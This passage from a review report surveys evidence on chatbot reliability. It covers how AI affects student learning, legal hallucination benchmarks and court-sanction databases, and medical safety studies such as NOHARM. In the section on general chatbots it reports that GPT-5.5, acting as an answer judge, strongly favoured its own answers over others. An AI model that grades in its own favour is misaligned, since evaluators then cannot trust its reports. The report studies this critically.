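Experiments outside law and medicine have found clearer harm. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) studied about 1,000 high-school students practicing mathematics. Students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% worse on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practiced alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an assistant that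 gave the solution if they typed "answer?". After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it solved fewer problems and gave up more readily than those who had worked without one.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a better result for undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Students who used AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterward, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

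It is plausible that AI does harm when it replaces the thinking students need to practice, and can help when they still have to do that thinking. This would explain why the fractions and Minnesota experiments had different results. But the experiments also differed in their participants, subject and AI, so this explanation remains a guess. A better test would randomly assign first-year students to learn with or without a chatbot for a year, then measure how well they work alone and how many planted errors they catch in a chatbot's draft.

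### An unaided first attempt

Teachers who want to allow some chatbot use have proposed several arrangements. The simplest is for students to try the work alone before consulting one. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia's medical school, tells students to use their brain first and AI second, and then to reflect on whether the AI helped. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, gives the same advice to qualified doctors.

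This preserves the struggle that Bajaj and Sakran value, and the student still sees what she missed. It also produces the first answer needed for the RAIR and RSR measures, so a teacher could track whether a student is getting better at telling good advice from bad. But a student working at home can write down a token guess, or ask the chatbot first and pretend she didn't. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has her students solve problems in class with their laptops closed.

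Bajaj and Sakran also want trainees to regularly handle some cases entirely without AI, much as US aviation regulators recommend that pilots sometimes fly by hand. But if AI improves a doctor's decisions, withholding it could hurt a real patient. Trainees can avoid this risk by practicing on past cases. On a live case, they could commit to an answer first, then look at the AI's answer before anyone acts.

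### Staged access

Under staged access, students use a chatbot only after they have learned the basics. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' use of AI tools in clinical care until they reach basic competence. Schwarcz would train law students to use AI in their second and third years. Liu and colleagues would have medical students concentrate on how diseases work so that they can judge whether an AI's diagnosis makes physical sense. They would leave joint decision-making with AI mostly to residency.

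The year of study is a crude measure of readiness. A third-year law student who has never taken tax law is still a beginner in tax. A school could instead give access subject by subject, once a student has shown that she can do the work alone and find errors in an AI's version of it. That would take far more testing, and it would still depend on students not using the chatbot on their phones. Limiting the chatbot to hints, as Bastani and colleagues did, may be easier than restricting access, though a student could still get the full answer from another chatbot.

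### DEFT-AI

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a way for a teacher to question a student who has used AI, which they published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They call it DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Suppose a resident says that a breathless patient has heart failure and that a chatbot agrees. Following the steps as Ochsner describes them, the conversation might go like this:

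1. **Diagnosis.** The teacher asks what the resident thought was wrong and what she typed into the chatbot, to separate her reasoning from its output.
2. **Evidence.** The teacher asks what supports heart failure, what counts against it, and whether she read the sources the chatbot cited.
3. **Feedback.** The resident works out where her reasoning differed from the chatbot's, and which was right.
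4. **Teaching.** The teacher fills the gaps, perhaps by explaining how a clot in the lung can look similar, and why a vague question got a vague answer.
5. **AI recommendation.** The teacher advises her on how to use the tool safely from then on.

The method does not depend on a ban, so the resident has less reason to hide what she did. It also makes her defend an answer she might otherwise have copied. AAAAI (2026), the American professional body for allergy specialists, recommends the method to people who train allergy fellows.

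DEFT-AI's weak point is its first step, because a resident who has already read the chatbot's answer may sincerely remember its reasoning as her own. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the trainee states her reasoning before she sees the AI's recommendation. Either version needs a teacher who knows the subject well enough to spot what both the resident and the chatbot missed, and who has time to question the resident. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, note that teaching in emergency departments often happens in short, interrupted intervals. Abdulnour and colleagues presented DEFT-AI in a review article, not a trial, so the case for it rests for now on the older idea that students learn when someone makes them explain their reasoning.

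## How often chatbots are wrong about the law

The best new models seldom make things up in legal work, but they still leave a lot out. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ranks models on 120 legal tasks, such as reading the contracts of a company for sale and writing a report for the buyer's lawyers. In early December 2026, the leader was Astra for Law 6.2, which OpenAI released in November. It made about three seriously misleading false statements per 100 tasks, but met all the graders' requirements on only 20.8% of the tasks.

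Many lawyers know the much older finding that legal research tools hallucinate on 17% to 33% of questions. It comes from products that researchers tested in 2024, but papers from 2026, including *Commit or Abstain?*, still cite it.

### The first tests

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose chatbots about federal court cases without letting them search. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and others asked what the court had decided. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%, though Magesh and colleagues, who include Dahl, put the top of the range at 82%. These rates are for chatbots working from memory, which is roughly how the lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT.

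Magesh and colleagues then tested products that search a legal database before answering. They wrote 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't drop the ones the products got right. Some were ordinary research questions, including old bar exam questions. Others depended on the law of a particular place or a recent change in the law, asked for a simple fact about a case, or contained a false premise.

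The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and supported by its sources. They used their broad definition of hallucination, which includes misgrounded answers. They classed an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no source.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Ask Practical Law AI, which is also sold by Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI. That low rate is not worth much if it comes from not answering, and more than 60% of the tool's answers were incomplete.

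One of Westlaw's answers cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court can't excuse a missed deadline even if the other side never objects. In 2004, the Supreme Court held that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional. A lawyer who trusted the answer might have dropped a late claim even though her opponent had already lost the right to object to the delay.

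Thomson Reuters objected to the study twice. The first version covered only Ask Practical Law AI because the researchers couldn't get access to Westlaw's tool, and the company complained that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product for such questions. It then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often. The company replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that its customers rarely asked questions like these.

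The researchers had included trick questions on purpose, because real users also start from mistaken premises. They also pointed out that the vendors had published no evidence for their own claims. Thomson Reuters was probably right that its typical customer would have seen an error rate below 33%, but nobody outside the company could check the 90% figure.

### Lawyers and AI on the same questions

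*VLAIR*, a report published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI, compared AI products with lawyers. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions typical of everyday practice, along with model answers. Vals AI gave the questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

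The lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, and the AI products scored about 80%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized products but scored 6 points lower on the quality of its sources. That difference matters to a lawyer who has to check the answer, because good sources make checking quicker.

These results don't establish that AI is better than lawyers at research. One US firm supplied all the lawyers, so they may not be typical of the profession. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for omissions, but they got fewer zeros than the AI products. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, as a lawyer normally would when a client's question is unclear. Each question also came with a hint about which jurisdiction's law to search.

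The choice of products is a bigger problem. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing, although their tools are among the best known. Vendors volunteered for the study and could withdraw before publication, so a company that expected a poor score could avoid having it published. At least one participant was also a customer of Vals AI.

Most participants did worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's didn't drop. The hardest one covered the law in all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but cited poor sources.

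### Newer models and stricter grading

A year later, Vals AI set a harder test. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practicing lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law. They listed the points a correct answer to each question had to contain, about nine on average. The researchers gave the questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it made every point and its links led to the authorities it named.

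Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most questions, at 42.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 40.0%. The weakest model passed 12.6%. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. Strict grading can produce a gap this large even when a model is good at each part of a question. For example, a model with an independent 91% chance of making each of nine points would make all nine only about 43% of the time.

On average across the models, the answers to 29.5% of the questions missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% of the answers made every point but failed because a link was broken or led to something else.

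In one published question, a Virginia trucking company wants to know whether it can stop paying for two refrigerated trailers it leased. The cooling failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the lease requires payment regardless of any defect. Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one of the 12 required points. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 made all 12 but cited nothing. Both answers failed. A lawyer could build on either answer but shouldn't send either to the client unchanged.

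GPT-5.4 did the grading. On a sample, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of individual points, while the lawyers agreed with one another on 83.4%, so its grading seems about as reliable as a lawyer's. The 42.9% result shows that the best of these models often needed correcting. But no lawyers took the test, so the result doesn't show whether a lawyer given the same three hours would have needed less correction.

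Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on different tasks. The tasks come from Harvey, a legal AI company, and include the source documents, so they test reading and drafting more than research. Three AI models grade the results and check them against the documents for false statements.

| Model | Share of requirements met | Work with no fault found | Serious false statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
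| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |

Each row is for the model's highest effort setting. Muse Spark met the largest share of the requirements among the 15 top-ranked entries and also made the most false statements. A law firm that chose a tool by how thorough its reports looked could end up with the one that makes the most false statements. Error rates also vary so much between models that a single rate for "AI" is not very useful to a lawyer using one product.

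### Why the studies seem to disagree

Magesh and colleagues found the best legal product accurate 65% of the time. Vals AI put its products at about 80% in 2025, then passed its best model on only 42.9% of questions in 2026. The models did not get better and then worse. The 2025 products were at least a year newer than those in the Stanford tests, and law firms wrote the questions to be typical, whereas the Stanford team included some to expose weaknesses. The definition of a good answer also changed each time. The table shows how the three studies would probably have graded the same answers:

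| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI, 2025 | Drozdov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, but without a minor point the graders wanted | Accurate | Most of the marks | Fail |
| Right conclusion, but with an extra citation to a real case that doesn't support it | Hallucination | Fewer marks for sources | Could pass, if the link is genuine |
| No answer found | Incomplete | Few marks or none | Fail |

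The study that is strictest about omissions may therefore be more lenient about irrelevant citations. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a standard that would cover both. Graders would check whether the cited authority supports each important claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. They would also check what the answer left out. This is closer to what a careful supervising lawyer does, but it would be slow and expensive to apply to thousands of answers.

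### The record of court cases

The best record of AI errors that reached a court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It omits mere allegations, with a few exceptions.

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 in his database on October 12, or about two-thirds. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to get there.

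People representing themselves account for about 60% of the cases and lawyers for about 40%, according to figures UNC Law Library took from the database in June. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), says the cost of lawyers pushes people toward free or cheap AI tools. People without lawyers may also get worse answers from these tools than a lawyer would. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests that they describe their problems in everyday terms, and that a model may build on their mistaken ideas about the law.

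Most of the recorded errors are invented cases. The 50 newest decisions in the database in late January 2026 break down as follows (some involved more than one kind of error):

| Kind of error | Decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented case | 47 |
| Real source misrepresented | 17 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Overturned case cited as good law | 2 |

Tests of newer tools would suggest nearly the reverse, since those tools mostly cite real sources. Some of the people in these cases probably used free chatbots without search. Invented cases are also the easiest error for a judge to notice, so they would make up most of the list even if misrepresented real cases were more common in the filings.

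The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. But decisions can take time to reach the database, so the fourth-quarter figure will probably rise.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That may be right, but *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Perhaps the search tools around the models have improved more than the models themselves, or lawyers have become more careful after reading about sanctions.

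### The British cases and the prosecutor

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom. On October 28, Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it had reached 100 entries, up from 76 on September 3. He provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. About a quarter come from employment tribunals, where many people argue their own cases.

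Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI or behaved badly. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau's count includes other kinds of misuse. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep.

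The next case on Lee's list involved Ravinder Dhillon, a senior crown prosecutor. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported in November that she had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Search engines now often show such answers above the ordinary results, so a lawyer at a firm that bans chatbots can still pick up a false citation from a web search.

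### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so these counts can't be turned into an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented US hallucination cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That comparison is not very informative, because many of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI, and many would have had no legal brief.

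The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{filings made with AI} \times \text{share with a false authority} \times \text{share caught and recorded}$$

Suppose people make 100,000 filings with AI, 2% contain a false authority, and courts catch and record a tenth of those. The database gains 200 cases. If AI use then doubles while the tools become twice as reliable, it gains 200 again. If courts also become twice as good at catching errors, it gains 400, and the tools look worse although they have improved. (These figures are invented.)

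Detection has changed, partly because software can now help. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, which found at least two hallucinations in a brief from a Kansas case where the court had not determined whether there were any. The journalist Evan Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that opponents can now recover the cost of contesting fake citations, which gives them a reason to look for fakes.

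Many errors never appear in any database. Lee told the Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts don't publish their decisions. A lawyer may also withdraw a bad citation before the judge writes about it, or the case may settle. The databases are good evidence that these errors happen in real courts, and they show what the known ones look like. But they can't show whether a lawyer is more likely to make such an error than a person representing themselves, or whether one chatbot is safer than another.

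### Which legal tasks are safer

Asking a chatbot to cite legal authorities from memory is still a bad idea. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without search, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling the right citations. Most gave a specific wrong answer rather than none. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 passed 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. The weakest model with search in that test did better than the strongest without it, so a lawyer should check that a tool has searched before considering which model it uses.

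Models working from memory seem less likely to be wrong about statutes than about case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an expert checked exam answers by models including OpenAI's o3 and found that 66.9% of their references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. Giving the models the text of the law reduced the errors. Japan relies more on written codes than the United States does, so the gap might be different for American law.

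Using AI to survey many states' laws is risky, even with specialized legal tools. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states had particular unemployment insurance rules. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw found 91% of the rules that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules. A lawyer can correct Westlaw's list of states by reading the statutes it cites, but she would have to research the states missing from Lexis+ AI's list to correct that one.

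The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%, or 92% after they corrected for rules missing from the official list they used as the answer key. They made these corrections only for STARA, so its lead over the commercial tools may be smaller than it looks. Still, a team of government lawyers had spent more than six months on the official list, and a well-designed tool could find rules they had missed.

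Models also do worse on questions where authorities conflict. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, they gave passing answers to 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, against 29.9% of the others. They did best on health law (44.2%) and worst on family law (14.9%), perhaps because family law varies more from state to state. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, at 28.7%. By contrast, models did badly on recent changes to statutes in the Indian contract-law test described earlier, and the ability to search may explain the difference.

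The safest use in these tests is probably reading and drafting from documents that the lawyer supplies, with a model that rarely makes false statements. She still has to check its work for omissions. Narrow questions are also safer. Models passed 41.8% of the questions whose answers required six points or fewer, but only 15.2% of those that required 13 or more. A lawyer could break a long question into short ones, but she would then have to work out herself how the answers affect one another.

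## How often chatbots are wrong about medicine

Medical chatbots, like the best legal ones, now make most of their serious errors by leaving things out. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on the kind of question a family doctor sends to a specialist. In the team's revised results from July 2026, the best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

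### Why exam scores say little about safety

Chatbots do extremely well in medical exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% on a set of US licensing exam questions, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. But an exam question supplies the necessary facts and includes the right answer among the options. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote exam questions so that the right answer was "None of the above". Scores fell sharply, in one case from 85% to 60%.

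Exams also count every mistake the same. A model that gets 3% of the questions wrong would get the same score whether it chose the second-best antibiotic or one that the patient is allergic to. Because test-takers pick from a list of answers, an exam can't show what they would have forgotten without one. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which physicians graded chatbots' replies to questions from real patients and found 5% to 13% unsafe.

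### Measuring harm

The NOHARM cases come from Stanford's health system, where primary care doctors send written questions to specialists, who answer from the medical record without seeing the patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

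| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out | Mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it | Mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had developed a rash and unstable blood pressure in reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her doctor asked whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and its answer contained no errors. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

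A system that recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases. Those errors could only be omissions, so 37% of the cases must have had at least one step that was dangerous to leave out. The best system missed such a step in at most about 8% of those cases. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed such a step in about half of those cases.

Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own tool ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools they tested. General models did better when the researchers asked them for complete recommendations, while the clinical tools did slightly worse. A doctor using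 a general chatbot could therefore ask explicitly for tests, treatment, counseling and follow-up. Every model did worse when the researchers added details that should not have changed the advice, though the clinical tools were less affected.

These rates probably overstate how often patients would be harmed. The AI program that graded the answers agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, but it often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The risk to patients is greatest when a doctor treats the answer as a complete plan.

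Doctors leave things out too. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases, and those who worked without AI scored below the leading models. The comparison may favor the models somewhat, because eight language models suggested the actions on the grading list, and a doctor gets no credit for a good idea that isn't on it. Doctors in a study may also write down less than they would for a patient.

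### OpenEvidence and the general chatbots

Whether doctors should prefer a specialized tool to a general chatbot is in dispute. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, side with the specialized tool, as the NOHARM results do. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost:

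| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Physicians considered OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38.1% of direct comparisons and saw no difference or preferred Claude in the rest, so OpenEvidence's lead is smaller than it may look. GPT-5.5 may have been rated lower because its answers were usually the shorter of the two, and every system was rated more accurate when its answer was the longer one.

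*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The version published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 compared newer general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (Spichak, *Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026). On HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6% (EMARKETER). The general models also did better on 100 questions from practicing physicians, with 12 physicians grading the answers blind. On those questions, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries above Google's search results (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, 2026).

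OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, objecting that the general models could have seen the benchmark answers in training, a problem the journal's reviewers had also raised. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build their own product. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stands by the results and the disclosures. But OpenEvidence had a stake in the other study, by Feng and colleagues. It ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it emailed completed the evaluation.

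AI models graded the HealthBench answers, which is a good reason to discount the scores. When Feng and colleagues had models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'.

That still leaves two blind comparisons by physicians with opposite results. Feng and colleagues point out that the Nature Medicine questions came from an institution's private version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. Doctors probably ask each kind different questions, so both results could be right. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Neither comparison gives an error rate, because the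 better of two answers can still be wrong.

### Diagnosis with full and partial information

Doctors have to consider what might be wrong with a patient before most of the test results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) found that chatbots were weakest at this stage. The study took 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, through 29 teaching cases one step at a time. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but many failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

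That failure rate sounds worse than it is, because a model failed a question if it left out any right option or included any wrong one. As in the strictest legal test, it could fail most questions while judging most of the options correctly. Average accuracy over all the stages was between 81% and 90%, though this measure apparently allowed partial credit. Still, the models were weaker at differential diagnosis, where accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower than for the final diagnosis in the researchers' statistical model.

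The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning mode, so a doctor using the same models with their usual settings might get better answers. No doctors took the test, so it doesn't show whether doctors' lists would have been better.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of patients admitted with poisoning, seems to contradict these findings. DeepSeek scored a nearly perfect 4.98 for its differential diagnoses. But doctors did significantly better at stating the actual diagnosis, and GPT-5.1 tended to list the right diagnosis without ranking it first. The results may differ from the earlier ones because the poisoning study rewarded comprehensive lists, while Rao and colleagues failed an answer if it included even one extra condition. A chatbot's list could therefore remind a doctor of a disease she hadn't considered, even if she gives little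 weight to its first choice.

Researchers have mostly tested newer models on complete cases. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight models write second opinions on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first on every component. But the cases were already published, so the models may have seen them in training. The ranking also doesn't measure how often the best model would mislead a doctor.

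### Treatment and dosing

Normand and colleagues tested whether a model could review patients' medication using real records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and gave it no drug reference to consult. An expert clinician judged its reviews of 277 patients.

The model flagged all 206 patients whose medication needed attention, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 whose medication was fine. But of those 206 patients, it identified every problem and proposed a fully correct remedy for only 71 (34%). Including the 59 patients it rightly did not flag, 46.9% of its reviews were entirely correct.

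Only 14% of its failures were factual errors, such as claiming that a brand of heart medicine contained an opioid. More often the model got the pharmacology right but misjudged the situation. It recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure restart all the heart drugs she had stopped nine months earlier, although treatment at that stage often puts comfort ahead of guidelines. It told another patient to stop one of her two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, when she needed both strengths to make up her dose. It told a third to stop amitriptyline immediately instead of tapering it.

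Normand and colleagues also asked what would have happened if someone had followed the faulty advice without review. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, a recommendation to stop a heart rhythm drug immediately, could have caused severe harm.

The results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The clinician saw the model's answer before judging each patient, and the researchers estimate that this raised the measured accuracy of its flags by at least 8 percentage points. The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers reran it on patients it had first cleared, it cleared them again only 63% of the time. On the other hand, it had only coded entries to work from, without the notes in which a doctor might have explained an unusual prescription.

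This was the strongest model the team tested, and much stronger ones have appeared since. They would probably make fewer factual errors, but they still couldn't account for a patient's decision to decline a treatment if nobody had recorded it. More capable models may therefore help less here than access to the full notes or a habit of asking for missing information.

A similar gap between following guidelines and treating the patient appeared in Kenya. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics that used a model in 2024. The model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of cases contained an actively harmful recommendation. In 8.0% of cases, the model helped to completely remove risks found in the clinicians' first notes.

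Drug choice in a narrower setting looks safer. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* describes a system for hospital patients with pneumonia. Specialists reviewed 45 of its errors and judged 43 of them safe but suboptimal. The other two were potentially unsafe because the system had not adequately accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function. These counts cover only errors, so they don't show how many patients would receive unsafe advice. The two unsafe errors suggest that a doctor checking a chatbot's dose should look at the kidney and liver results first.

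### Reading and summarizing records

Real medical notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences, and models can misread them. In the Kenyan clinics, the model hallucinated in 3.4% of cases, most often because it expanded an acronym wrongly or confused a drug name.

*BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from clinical practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score in several specialties, including neurology, where it scored 76.0, and pharmacology, where it scored only 39.7. Models with extra medical training did no better than general ones, so a developer's description of a model as medical is not a good reason for a doctor to assume that it reads charts well. The clinical tools in the NOHARM test are different because they search for sources.

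Omissions seem to matter less in summaries than in advice. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) developed a way to grade errors in consultation summaries. Normand and colleagues report that the study found hallucinations far more likely than omissions to be clinically significant. This is nearly the reverse of the NOHARM result, but the difference between the tasks could explain it. Much of what a summary leaves out is unimportant, and the full record may still contain the rest. An invented allergy or diagnosis goes into the chart, where other doctors may act on it for years. When a doctor asks for advice, by contrast, a step the chatbot leaves out may never occur to anyone.

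### Triage and chatbots used by the public

Patients also ask chatbots whether they need a doctor. In a randomized experiment published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever method they would normally use at home.

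When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Many gave the chatbot incomplete information, and some overlooked a correct suggestion in its reply.

The participants were imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or be too frightened to. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions. Still, the experiment is a good reason for doctors to ask a patient what she typed as well as what the chatbot answered. If she left out a fever, a sensible answer to her question could be wrong for her illness.

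In another 2026 study in Nature Medicine, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested triage directly by giving written cases to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026. As mentioned earlier, it underrated about half of the emergencies. It recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

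OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that it keeps updating the model. A conversation does let a chatbot ask about a missing symptom, but the Oxford experiment suggests that it can also make the result worse, because many people type less complete descriptions than the written cases in both studies. In a structured test of OpenEvidence by Jia and colleagues, the errors leaned toward caution. That is better for a patient with chest pain, but it can also fill emergency rooms with people who don't need to be there.

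### Safer and riskier uses

The safest use is probably looking up a specific fact with a source, such as a standard dose, because a clinician can quickly confirm the answer. A chatbot can also suggest diagnoses to consider, as long as the doctor doesn't assume the list is complete.

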